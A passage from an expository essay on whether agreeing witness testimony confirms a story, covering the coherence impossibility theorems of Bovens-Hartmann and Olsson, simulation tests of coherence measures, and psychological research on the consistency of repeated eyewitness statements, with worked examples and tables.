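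The coins have a strange side effect. If neither bystander says "green", that is also twice as likely if the van was green. Huemer showed that this happens whenever his condition holds and neither report has any credibility in the original sense. To avoid it, he proposed a different meaning for that phrase. Anna's report should leave the probability unchanged if Ben does not agree with her:

P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A)

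This removes the side effect but leaves Lewis with most of what he wanted. A juror who has heard only Anna doesn't yet know what Ben will say. If he agrees, the probability will rise above its starting point, and if he doesn't, it will return to that point. The juror's current probability must be an average of those two values, so Anna's report has already raised it.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that the result depends on the probabilistic framework. He models the witnesses with Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence instead. With one witness, the hypotheses that she is truthful and that she is misleading explain her report equally well, and each scores 2 points. With two witnesses who agree and have had no observed contact, the best consistent division into accepted and rejected claims scores 12 points and accepts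 that both witnesses are truthful and independent. In this model, a report that gave no support alone helps to establish the claim once a second witness agrees, as BonJour said it could.

Poston's result depends heavily on what he includes in the network, though. By his count, the story that both witnesses are misleading and colluding scores 11. The truthful story scores one point more because the witnesses' independence explains why nobody saw them in contact. Without that observation the two stories tie, so the witnesses' agreement alone doesn't favor either one. The network also leaves out the possibility that both witnesses independently made the same mistake.

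In a second paper, *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), Poston stays within probability theory and argues that agreement can change whether a report counts as evidence. One night he saw an odd shadow in his toddler's bedroom. Later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said it too. The children often made up animals, and Poston had thought nothing of the shadow or the toddler's remark, but after his daughter's remark he searched the room and found a snake.

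Poston then considers a model of Olsson's in which the witnesses are either all perfectly reliable or all guessing. In this model, a single report has no effect only if the hearer is certain that the witnesses are guessing, and ordinary Bayesian updating can never overturn a certainty. Poston therefore proposes a different rule, under which learning that reports cohere can make it rational to give up that certainty. He compares this to treating a coin as fair until it lands heads 723 times in 1,000 tosses.

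It is simpler to suppose that the hearer was never quite certain. If the witnesses have a 0.1% chance of being reliable, and there are 100 suspects as before, one report raises the probability that John did it from 1% to 1.1%, which most people would call no effect. Two reports raise it to 10%, and three to 91%. Such witnesses are convincing together even though each seems worthless alone, which may be why BonJour's claim is so tempting. The theorem still holds, because each witness's individual credibility is slightly above zero.

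*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. For example, if Anna and Ben both mention that the robber was carrying a birdcage, they probably both saw him.

### Many statements from one source

A long, consistent account from one person should count for less than agreement among many independent witnesses. If Anna names John again the next day, her second statement depends on whatever produced the first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she recognized the robber and will always name him, a 30% chance that she has fixed on a wrong name and will stick to it, and a 40% chance that she picks a name at random each time. After she names John once, the probability that he did it is about 30%. After she names him twice, it is about 50%, and it stays there however often she repeats it.

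Her consistency nearly rules out that she is guessing anew each time, because a guesser would repeat the same name only 1% of the time. But it doesn't show whether she knows the name or has settled on a mistake, since she would repeat it either way. Ben's report is stronger evidence than her repetition because, if the name is wrong, he would have had to settle on the same mistake separately.

The same limit applies when one source makes many different claims. A detailed account gives a careless inventor more chances to contradict herself, so its consistency can help rule out careless invention. But people fit later claims to earlier ones. If Anna has mistaken the robber for John, whom she knows, she may describe John's coat and limp. These details will all match John, but they will all come from the same mistake.

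One person can still have several partly independent pieces of evidence. Roche quotes an example from the philosopher James Van Cleve, in which someone remembers a commotion in the night, the smell of a skunk and a lid on the garbage can, and now sees the can knocked over. Hearing, smell and sight don't get their information from one another, so their agreement is good evidence of a skunk for the person who had these experiences. A juror who hears about them relies on that person's memory and honesty for all of them, and if he made up the skunk, he probably made up the smell too.

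### How people weigh agreeing testimony

People seem to follow at least the outline of this theory. In *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, Harris and Hahn (2009) examined a version of Bayes' theorem that includes coherence explicitly, alongside prior beliefs and witness reliability. Their participants judged how believable sets of witness testimonies were, and the results suggest that they were sensitive to all the factors that should matter. But people can be sensitive to a factor without weighing it correctly. A juror who went from 30% to 50% after hearing Ben would be sensitive to his agreement with Anna but would give it far too little weight.

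People may also fail to notice whether agreement comes from several sources or from one. Foster (2021), in *The Consistency of Repeated Witness Testimony Leads Triers-of-Fact to Over-Rely*, describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a crime and then read three reports, either from three different witnesses or from a single witness. The misleading claims appeared in one report or in all three. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues report in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation* that repeating the claims made people more susceptible to them and more confident that the witnesses were accurate, while the number of witnesses had no such effect. A juror who reasoned this way would give Anna's second telling as much weight as Ben's report.

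## Why no measure of coherence can rank stories by their probability

Ben's agreement with Anna makes it more probable that John is the robber. It does not follow that the better a set of independent reports fits together, the more probable it is. If it did, a juror could compute a coherence score for each of two stories and believe the one with the higher score. A coherence measure that allowed this would be truth-conducive, meaning that a higher score always goes with a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. Philosophers have argued mostly about which probability this means and which other things have to be equal.

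### Tweety and the penguin

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth-conducive, because adding an explanation to a story can make it more coherent but can't make it more probable. In their example, which Olsson retells, several witnesses saw a Mr Dunnit commit a murder and another saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which would explain the conflicting sightings.

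The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Tweety the penguin. Jane tells you that Tweety is a bird, Carl that he cannot fly, and Rick that he is a penguin. Rick's claim makes the other two fit together, but the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two together.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison leaves out some of the evidence. You know that Jane, Carl and Rick made their reports, so you should compare these two probabilities:

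P(bird, can't fly | Jane's and Carl's reports)

P(bird, can't fly, penguin | Jane's, Carl's and Rick's reports)

Bovens and Olsson gave an example in which the larger and more coherent set is also the more probable one. Tweety can provide another. Suppose he is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo, and each report is independent and ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. To find the weight of each kind of animal, multiply its number by ten for every report that is true of it. (The zoo is invented.)

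| Kind of animal | Number | Weight after Jane and Carl | Weight after Rick as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other flightless birds | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Birds that fly | 480 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Other animals that can't fly | 490 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Bats | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2% and the chance that he is a penguin is 1%. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the chance that he is a flightless bird is 17%. After Rick's report, the chance that he is a penguin is 48%, so the longer story is now more probable than the shorter one was.

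Klein and Warfield were still right about stories judged on the same evidence. Once Rick has spoken, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird of some kind is 53%, which is higher than 48%, as it has to be.

Olsson thinks that coherence matters only for claims that somebody has reported, believed or remembered. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, disagree, because scientists can ask which of several theories is most coherent even if no witness has reported any of them. This dispute doesn't affect a juror, who does have reports. But a less coherent story from excellent witnesses can be more probable than a more coherent story from poor ones, so a fair comparison requires equally reliable witnesses. They must also be independent, so that none has copied another, and individually credible. If all these conditions hold, is the more coherent story always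 the more probable one?

### Three claims about a robber

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) showed that no measure of coherence can rank stories by their probability. They consider n witnesses who each report a different claim. A witness makes the report with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of a report is p/q. Let x be the inverse of this ratio, q/p. They define reliability as 1 − x, so a reliability of 0.9 means a likelihood ratio of 10, and a reliability of 0.5 means a ratio of 2.

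Let a₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. If exactly i claims are false, the chance of hearing all n reports is pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ. Putting this into Bayes' theorem and dividing everything by pⁿ gives:

P(all claims true | all reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Now compare two robberies, each with 100 equally likely suspects and three witnesses. At the harbour, the witnesses say that the robber has a beard, a tattoo and a woollen cap. At the sports club, they say that he rows, boxes and plays tennis. The robberies are invented, but the proportions come from Bovens and Hartmann:

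| Robbery | Suspects who fit all three claims | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Probability of the story, likelihood ratio 10 | Probability of the story, likelihood ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 5 | 30 | 10 | 55 | 61% | 17% |
| Sports club | 5 | 20 | 70 | 5 | 65% | 15% |

With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of the harbour's story is 5 / (5 + 30/10 + 10/100 + 55/1,000). Each false claim makes the reports ten times less likely, so if the story is false, the man probably fits two of the three claims. The harbour has more such men than the club, which makes its story less probable. With a likelihood ratio of only 2, the witnesses could easily have made two mistakes, and the 70 club members who play exactly one sport make the club's story less probable than the harbour's. The two stories are equally probable at a likelihood ratio of 5.

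This means that any measure that scores the two stories differently will misrank them for some witnesses. A coherence measure uses only the probabilities of the contents, so its scores stay the same when better witnesses replace worse ones. If it scores the harbour story higher, its ranking is wrong when the witnesses have a likelihood ratio of 10, and if it scores the club story higher, its ranking is wrong when the ratio is 2. Bovens and Hartmann therefore didn't need to decide which measure was correct.

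Most people would call the harbour story more coherent. Beards, tattoos and caps tend to go together there, whereas club members who row mostly don't box. If the partial matches are spread evenly over the three claims, the harbour story scores about 2.2 on the Shogenji measure and the club story about 0.7. The Glass-Olsson scores are 0.11 and 0.05. Both measures therefore give the higher score to the story that is less probable when the witnesses are good.

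Both stories start with a prior probability of 5%. Bovens and Hartmann chose equal priors to answer an objection to a simpler example, in which one pair of claims had a prior probability of 20% and the other 10%. A critic could say that those pairs differed in how expected they were, and not just in coherence. Requiring equal priors does help for pairs, since the Glass-Olsson score is then always higher for the more probable pair. Bovens and Hartmann say that this holds for all existing measures, but the Shogenji measure can fail even here. Suppose two claims are both true of 10 suspects out of 100. If one claim is true of 50 suspects and the other of 10, the Shogenji score is 2. If each claim is true of 29, the score is 1.2, although this second pair is more probable whenever the witnesses are equally reliable.

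### Which assumption to give up

Bovens and Hartmann present their result as a conflict between four assumptions:

1. Separability: the more coherent a set of reported claims is, the more probable it is, other things being equal.
2. Holism: coherence applies to whole sets of claims, of any size.
3. Ordering: for any two sets, one is more coherent than the other or they are equally coherent, and these comparisons are transitive.
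4. Probabilism: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the contents.

This impossibility result has been compared to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Giving up Holism would mean checking each claim separately against one's background beliefs. That would avoid the contradiction, but it would ignore how well several doubtful reports fit one another, which was the reason to care about coherence.

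Bovens and Hartmann think Ordering is the weakest of the four. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they measure coherence by how much the reports raise the hearer's confidence, divided by how much they would have raised it if the claims were all equivalent. This ratio depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so Bovens and Hartmann call one set of claims more coherent than another only if the comparison comes out the same way at every level of reliability. On this view, neither the harbour story nor the club story is more coherent than the other, and they aren't equally coherent either.

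Meijs and Douven, like Olsson (2005) in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, suggest calling such stories equally coherent instead. Bovens and Hartmann's original definition rules this out, because it also requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable. But Meijs and Douven see no reason why a coherentist has to accept that requirement. If truth-conduciveness only applies when one set is more coherent than the other, a tie can't violate it.

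These ties also force ties between stories that never change places. Suppose one of the harbour suspects who fit two claims fits none instead. The harbour story is now more probable than before at every reliability, but it still changes places with the club story as reliability varies. A truth-conducive measure must therefore score the old and new harbour stories equal to the club story, and so to each other, even though the new one is always more probable than the old. In general, two triples with the same prior change places whenever one has more suspects who fit exactly two claims and an even larger surplus of suspects who fit none. Chains of such ties connect almost all triples with the same prior, so the measure would have to give almost all of them the same score. The main exception is a triple of equivalent claims, because no other triple with that prior is ever more probable. Bovens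 and Hartmann's partial ranking does put the new harbour story above the old one.

### Two witnesses who say the same thing

Olsson proved a separate theorem about the simplest kind of agreement, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable or guessing, and the hearer doesn't know which. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, and let r now be the probability that a witness is reliable. A reliable witness makes the claim if and only if it is true. A guesser makes it with probability h either way, like someone drawing a suspect's name from a hat. A witness therefore makes the claim with probability r + (1 − r)h if it is true, and (1 − r)h if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives, after some simplification:

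P(claim | both reports) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Suppose Anna and Ben both name John. The probability that he did it depends on how many equally likely suspects there were:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | 3 suspects | 10 suspects | 100 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Adding suspects makes John less likely to be the robber before the witnesses testify, but it also makes two guessers less likely to both pick him. When witnesses are seldom reliable, the first effect is stronger up to a certain number of suspects, and the second is stronger beyond it. The probability that John is the robber, given that both witnesses name him, is lowest when h = r/(1 + r), which means there are 1 + 1/r suspects. That is 11 suspects if r is 10%, but only 3 if r is 50%.

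Because both witnesses say the same thing, a coherence measure's score for these agreements can depend only on h. If the measure gives a higher score when there are 10 suspects than when there are 3, as the Shogenji measure does, it ranks the agreements in the wrong order by probability when the witnesses have a 10% chance of being reliable. If it gives a higher score when there are 3 suspects, its ranking is wrong when that chance is 50%.

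Olsson's proof extends this to any two priors. The lowest point of the curve approaches 0 as r falls and one half as r approaches 1. So for any two priors below one half, he can choose r so that both lie above the lowest point, where a higher prior gives a higher final probability, or both lie below it, where a higher prior gives a lower one. Whichever prior gets the higher coherence score, one of these choices gives it the lower final probability. Another step covers priors of one half and above. A truth-conducive measure must therefore give every agreement between two such witnesses the same score, however surprising the agreement is. Olsson calls such a measure uninformative in these cases.

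The Glass-Olsson measure gives all of them a score of 1, so this theorem doesn't refute it. But Bovens and Hartmann's example does, because the measure scores the harbour story above the club story.

### How the two results differ

Olsson considers the two theorems logically unrelated. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of different claims that have the same prior probability, whereas Olsson's witnesses make the same claim and the prior varies. Bovens and Hartmann give each witness a fixed reliability in this proof, but in Olsson's model the hearer can learn about Anna's reliability from Ben's agreement. With 10 suspects and r at 10%, the chance that Anna is reliable stays at 10% after her report alone and rises to 17% once Ben also names John. Olsson thinks his model is closer to what C. I. Lewis had in mind, since Lewis's hearer doesn't know how reliable the reports are and can learn more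 about their reliability as they come in.

The different treatment of priors is more controversial. Olsson's comparison is unfair by Bovens and Hartmann's standard, because John's prior probability of guilt is one in three in one case and one in ten in the other. Olsson replies that the prior is too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" that must be equal. On the Shogenji measure, the coherence of two identical claims is 1/h, where h is their prior probability, so holding h fixed would also fix their coherence. Meijs and Douven answer that fixing the prior of a set still leaves infinitely many possible Shogenji scores if the claims can differ. That is true of sets in general, but the agreements in Olsson's theorem are between identical claims, so fixing the prior does fix the score.

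Olsson also argues that a ranking wouldn't be enough for Lewis, who wanted a high degree of coherence to make truth highly probable even when we don't know how reliable the sources are. In the table, Anna and Ben agree completely, but John is probably innocent if there are 10 suspects and Anna and Ben are seldom reliable.

### Attempts to make the comparison fairer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics, including Jonah Schupbach and Michael Huemer, have questioned what the theorems hold fixed, and this may be the least problematic way to resist them. Meijs and Douven propose holding fixed each claim's separate probability instead of the prior probability of the whole set. The two stories would then no longer be comparable, because about 28 suspects fit each claim at the harbour and about 42 fit each claim at the sports club.

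For pairs of claims, this works. If the separate probabilities and the reliability are equal, the pair that is more often true together is always more probable after the reports. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample in the literature for larger sets, though they had no proof that none existed. In fact, one is not hard to construct. Suppose there are 100 suspects in a fishing village and 100 at an evening school, and exactly 30 fit each of the three claims in both places:

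| Robbery | Fit all three claims | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Probability, likelihood ratio 10 | Probability, likelihood ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing village | 6 | 30 | 12 | 52 | 65% | 20% |
| Evening school | 5 | 6 | 63 | 26 | 80% | 19% |

If the partial matches are again spread evenly, any two of the traits occur together more often than chance would predict in the village, and less often than chance would predict at the school. The village story therefore scores higher on both the Shogenji and the Glass-Olsson measures, but the school story is much more probable if the witnesses are good.

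The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding more conditions may make coherence truth-conducive by definition. Tomoji Shogenji's defence of his own measure comes close to this. He held fixed the product of the claims' separate probabilities, which is the denominator of his formula. A higher score then just means a higher prior probability that all the claims are true, so his measure is bound to be truth-conducive for claims that nobody has reported. If one also holds that prior probability fixed, the score can't change.

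Meijs and Douven also point out that both theorems depend on a definition of reliability. One could define reliability only by how often a witness reports a claim when it is true, for example, and it is an open question whether an impossibility result would still follow. They mention a definition by Meijs that prevents reversals when the priors are equal, though they don't claim it is a good account of reliability. A new definition changes which witnesses count as equally reliable but leaves the probabilities in the table the same, and a juror whose witnesses all have a likelihood ratio of 10 still needs to know that the village story is less probable.

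### Independence and content

Gregory Wheeler, according to the same encyclopedia, mainly questions the assumption of independence. Huemer questions it too, and his weaker condition gave coherentists a reply in the dispute about witnesses with no individual credibility. It doesn't help them here, because truth-conduciveness is a claim about every case that meets the conditions, and weakening a condition only adds cases. Anna and Ben, as Olsson models them, are conditionally independent and individually credible, so they also satisfy Huemer's condition and remain a counterexample. To avoid the theorems' conclusion, a coherentist would need a condition that excludes such witnesses. But the agreement of witnesses who have never met and whose reports depend only on the facts is supposed to be the most impressive.

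Huemer has also questioned whether coherence depends only on the probabilities of the contents. Giving up that assumption would block both proofs, because the harbour story could then be more coherent than the club story when poor witnesses tell it and less coherent when good ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this abandons one of the clearest intuitions about coherence, that it is a property of what the sources claim. A juror would also have to know how reliable the witnesses were before she could tell how coherent their stories were, so she couldn't use coherence to make up for not knowing their reliability.

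### The exact result

No score can be computed only from the probabilities of the contents, make useful distinctions between stories, and always rank them correctly when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann's example shows this for three different claims, and Olsson's theorem shows it for two identical ones.

Agreement is still evidence. In Olsson's model, two matching reports always raise the claim's probability. With 100 suspects and two witnesses who each have a 10% chance of being reliable, the probability that John did it rises from 1% to 60%. The theorems don't establish how often a coherence score is wrong, or by how much. With good witnesses, the harbour and club stories differ in probability by only four percentage points, and the village and school stories by fifteen.

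The proofs also don't directly cover measures of explanatory coherence that don't use probabilities. Olsson thinks it plausible that these measures have the same problem, because the contents of the reports don't settle how probable the story is, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. Meijs and Douven raise the possibility that people's own judgments of coherence are a good guide to truth even if no formula is. They say this depends on what people and the world are like, and that it isn't obvious how to test it.

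A juror who knew the reliability of the witnesses and all the probabilities in Bovens and Hartmann's formula could calculate how probable each story is, and wouldn't need a coherence score. Most jurors don't know these things, and the theorems show that a coherence score can't always substitute for that knowledge.

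## Using coherence as a fallible guide

The impossibility theorems rule out a coherence score that always ranks stories correctly, but a score that usually does would still be useful. In a primary school, the taller of two children is usually the older one, so someone who knew only their heights would do well to guess that the taller child is older. Similarly, if more coherent stories are usually more probable, then a story's greater coherence is some evidence in its favour.

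### How often the more coherent story is more probable

Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, used computer simulations to argue that coherence is a fallible indicator of probability on several of the measures philosophers have proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability on almost all the established measures, though some measures do better than others.

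Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, compared coherence measures as rules of thumb for someone who knows only some of the relevant probabilities. The more that person knows, the more the measures differ in quality. When she knows very little, they are about equally good, and the story's prior probability is about as good a guide as any of them. This is awkward for coherentists, since a coherence score may be useful partly because it tends to be high for stories that were already probable.

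"Usually" also depends on which cases one counts. Olsson's model, in which each witness is either completely reliable or guessing, is simple enough to count them exactly. Suppose two witnesses agree on a suspect in each of two robberies, and the robberies have different numbers of suspects. The Shogenji measure gives the higher score to the agreement with more suspects. If r is the probability that a witness is reliable, Olsson's formula implies that this agreement is also the more probable one exactly when:

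(innocent suspects in one robbery) × (innocent suspects in the other) > 1/r²

The table shows how often the Shogenji measure ranks the two agreements correctly, counting every possible pair of different numbers of suspects once:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | 2 to 11 suspects | 2 to 21 suspects | 2 to 101 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 43% | 95% |
| 50% | 93% | 98% | over 99.9% |

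A success rate from a simulation is useful to a juror only if her cases resemble the simulated ones. A researcher who sampled robberies with up to 101 suspects could report that the measure works 95% of the time even with poor witnesses. But a small-town detective who used it with equally poor witnesses and never more than 11 suspects would get every comparison wrong.

### Hartmann and Trpin's test

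Hartmann and Trpin used simulations to test a new coherence measure. It divides the Glass-Olsson score of a set of claims by the score the claims would have if they were independent and each kept its own probability:

Hartmann-Trpin(A, B) = Glass-Olsson(A, B) / Glass-Olsson(A, B if independent)

Independent claims therefore score 1. For the two party guests, the reports score 0.93 when B avoids A and 4.25 when B likes A's company, which is the order Hartmann and Trpin wanted. A new claim can also make a story more coherent under this measure. With the zoo animals from the previous section, the claims that Tweety is a bird and that he can't fly score 0.06, and adding that he is a penguin raises the score to 3. But the claims that the murder suspect is a student and an octogenarian score about 35, which is even worse than their score of 20 on the Shogenji measure.

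The simulations test whether a measure can tell true stories from false ones. Each trial has five steps:

1. The program creates up to 100 possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and gives them random probabilities.
2. It creates a story of two to seven claims, choosing at random the worlds in which each claim is true.
3. It creates one piece of evidence for each claim in the same way. The evidence has to make its claim more probable.
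4. It picks the actual world at random from the worlds in which all the evidence is true. The story is true if all its claims are true in that world.
5. It calculates the story's coherence on each measure.

In each batch of trials, Hartmann and Trpin fixed the story's prior probability at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, so no measure could do well just by giving higher scores to stories that were probable to begin with. They judged each measure by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true story scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means that true stories always score higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

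They compared their measure with the Glass-Olsson measure and two others that average the overlap between groups of claims. All four did better than chance. With two, three or four claims, the differences between them were not statistically significant. With more claims, the new measure and Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann's averaging measure did significantly better than the other two. Neither was clearly better than the other, but the new measure is much easier to compute. It takes two overlap calculations for any number of claims, whereas the averaging measure takes 966 for seven claims and about 1.7 billion for twenty.

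Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is "likely to be our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is unavailable and true evidence supports each claim. This conclusion goes further than their test, which compared coherence measures with each other and with chance, but not with other guides such as a witness's eyesight or past record. They also claim their measure is better than pure correlation measures such as Shogenji's, but their simulations didn't include those measures.

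The results depend heavily on how the program generates its stories. Hartmann and Trpin point out that fairy tales are highly coherent, and they required true evidence for each claim so that the stories would have some connection to reality. A juror often doesn't know whether a witness's claims have such a connection. The program also selects claims without regard to whether they fit together, so its false stories are coherent only by luck. Liars choose claims because they fit together, so their false stories will score higher than the simulated ones, and a high score will be weaker evidence of truth than the AUC suggests.

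### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

When Anna and Ben both name John, a juror also gets evidence about how reliable Anna and Ben are. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, calls a coherence measure reliability conducive if a higher score implies a higher probability that the witnesses are reliable. He and Olsson showed in 2007 that the Shogenji measure has this property in a restricted kind of case.

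Olsson's model shows how agreement can be a better guide to the witnesses than to what they say. Suppose each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable:

| Suspects | Shogenji score | Probability that Anna is reliable | Probability that John did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 55% | 60% |

Going from 3 suspects to 10 makes Anna more likely to be reliable but John less likely to be guilty. In this model, the probability that Anna is reliable depends only on r and the Shogenji score, S, even if she and Ben make different claims:

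P(Anna is reliable | both reports) = r(1 − r + rS) / (1 − r² + r²S)

This always rises with S. But Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, objects to using such results to defend the Shogenji measure. He thinks coherence is agreement, and that we have to separate its effect on reliability from the effect of the claims' specificity. Anna and Ben agree completely in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in how specific it is to name John.

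Schubert went on to prove that no coherence measure is reliability conducive in general. An invented case with three witnesses shows how such a failure can happen. At a ferry terminal and at a theatre, each witness describes a different trait of a robber. There are 100 suspects in each place, and 20 of them have each trait. The last two columns give the probability that any one of the witnesses is reliable after all three have testified, for two values of r:

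| Robbery | Fit all three claims | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Shogenji score | Reliable, r = 10% | Reliable, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry terminal | 6 | 0 | 42 | 52 | 7.5 | 11% | 72% |
| Theatre | 2 | 27 | 0 | 71 | 2.5 | 13% | 61% |

When reliable witnesses are rare, all three are hardly ever reliable at once, so how well each pair of claims fits together matters more. Each pair of traits occurs together in 11 suspects at the theatre but only 6 at the terminal. When reliable witnesses are common, the number of suspects who fit all three claims matters more, and that number is higher at the terminal. A measure that scores the two stories differently will therefore be wrong about the witnesses for one of these values of r.

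### Coherent beliefs and coherent evidence

In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends a much weaker link between coherence and truth. Suppose you know only that Lucy has a certain belief. Roche argues that learning that her beliefs are coherent makes this one more probable, apart from odd cases such as the belief that she has no beliefs. If the belief is true, her beliefs are more likely to all be true. True beliefs can't contradict each other, so her beliefs are also more likely to be consistent, and therefore to be coherent. Support between two claims always runs both ways, so coherence also makes the belief more probable.

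The argument needs an extra condition, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be red, and learning that it is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche uses a condition that excludes such cases.

Coherence can raise a belief's probability by a tiny amount. If one of Lucy's beliefs is 50% likely to be true, and her beliefs would be coherent 50% of the time when it is true and 49.9% of the time when it is false, their coherence raises its probability to 50.05%. Roche does not claim that coherence makes a belief probable, or that more coherence makes it more probable.

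According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lydia McGrew proposed in 2016 that we ask instead whether the evidence coheres in favour of some hypothesis, which needn't be that all the reports are true. The evidence is coherent in this sense if its pieces together make the hypothesis more probable and each contributes to this effect. Coherence of this kind always supports the hypothesis, but only because it is defined that way.

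The two kinds of coherence can come apart. Suppose John bought a ski mask the day before a robbery and a train ticket to the mountains for the day after. These facts fit together very well, but they fit because skiers buy both. Suppose each fact alone would raise the probability that John is the robber from 1% to 5%, and that robbers who buy one are no more likely than other robbers to buy the other. Then:

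P(guilty | both facts) = 1% × 5 × 5 / Shogenji(mask, ticket)

If the two purchases were unrelated in the population as a whole, the probability that John is guilty would be 25%. If their Shogenji score is 5, the probability is 5%, the same as with one purchase alone. A prosecutor would do better with two facts that would be largely unrelated if John were innocent. Shogenji (2013), in *Coherence of the contents and the transmission of probabilistic support*, argues that coherence, as this score measures it, reduces the support that evidence passes to a hypothesis, though other relations among the contents can offset the loss.

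### Contradictions as a reason to doubt

Olsson denies that coherence is truth-conducive, but he holds that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs. Many people find this asymmetry plausible, since a contradiction proves that something is false, but no degree of coherence proves that anything is true.

The asymmetry clearly holds for contradictions, but it doesn't extend to low coherence scores. In the previous section's examples, a juror who doubted the evening school's story because of its low score would have made the same mistake as one who believed the fishing village's story because of its high score.

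Even a contradiction doesn't always count against the main claim. The encyclopedia credits McGrew's 2021 work with raising some complications about witness testimony. Minor contradictions between witnesses are an important case. If Anna says the robber's jacket was blue and Ben says it was black, at least one of them is wrong, but Ben probably didn't copy Anna.

Suppose again that there are 100 suspects, that Anna and Ben are each right 30% of the time when they work independently, and that there is a 50% chance that Ben copied Anna. After both name John, the probability that he did it is 36%. Now suppose that, whether or not John did it, witnesses would disagree about the jacket 30% of the time if they were independent and 2% of the time if one had copied the other. If Anna and Ben disagree about the jacket, the probability that John did it rises to 68%. If they agree, it falls slightly,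 to 34%.

Anna's and Ben's complete statements can't both be true, so the Shogenji and Glass-Olsson measures both give them a score of 0. McGrew's question is more useful here, because the juror wants to know whether John did it and can leave the colour of the jacket open. If she had been sure from the start that Ben hadn't copied Anna, the contradiction wouldn't have made John's guilt any more probable. The contradiction would also be worthless as evidence if Anna and Ben had planned it, since two liars who knew that jurors reason this way could agree to accuse John and then choose different colours for the jacket.

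## Checking a witness's repeated statements

Anna can contradict her own earlier statements as well as Ben's description of the jacket. She may describe the robber to a patrol officer that evening, to a detective a week later and to a court the following year, and the three accounts will almost certainly differ. Lawyers look for these differences. Glissan's 1991 guide for advocates recommends confronting a witness with a true inconsistency, or with one the advocate has managed to "manufacture".

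Psychologists distinguish three kinds of inconsistency between repeated statements. When Anna describes the robber a second time, she may leave out a detail she gave before, such as his rucksack. She may add a new one, such as a limp, which is called reminiscence. Or she may contradict herself by saying his jacket was black after first saying it was blue. Only the contradiction proves that she said something false, because the details she dropped or added could all be true.

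A juror also has to judge whether the changed detail is true separately from whether the rest of Anna's testimony is true. Researchers usually measure a witness's accuracy as the share of reported details that are correct, so a witness who remembers very little can still be highly accurate.

### What jurors and detectives expect

*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Brewer et al., 1999) reports that, of the behaviours on the witness stand they were asked about, potential jurors thought inconsistency with earlier statements was the strongest sign of inaccuracy. In *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making* (Berman and Cutler, 1996), people watched one of four versions of a videotaped trial that depended mainly on an eyewitness. They were less likely to convict if the witness contradicted herself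 and, to a lesser extent, if she only added something in court that she hadn't mentioned before.

Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, compared such beliefs with what witnesses actually remember. They showed 84 German police students a two-minute film in which a thief steals a wallet. The students wrote down what they remembered about half an hour later and again after a week. A separate group of 81 Dutch detectives, with an average of almost 20 years' experience, watched the film and estimated how accurate the witnesses had been:

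| Kind of detail | Actually correct | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Given both times | 92% | 55% |
| Dropped the second time | 86% | 38% |
| New the second time | 86% | 29% |
| Contradictory (second version) | 40% | 25% |

The detectives thought new details were hardly more likely to be true than contradictory ones. Nearly half of them attributed new details to outside influences, such as the media, other witnesses or the police. They also overestimated how common contradictions were. Only 3% of the details in the second statements contradicted the first, but detectives who had not yet taken their course's lessons on interviewing witnesses guessed 19%, and those who had taken them guessed 30%.

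### How far to trust a changed detail

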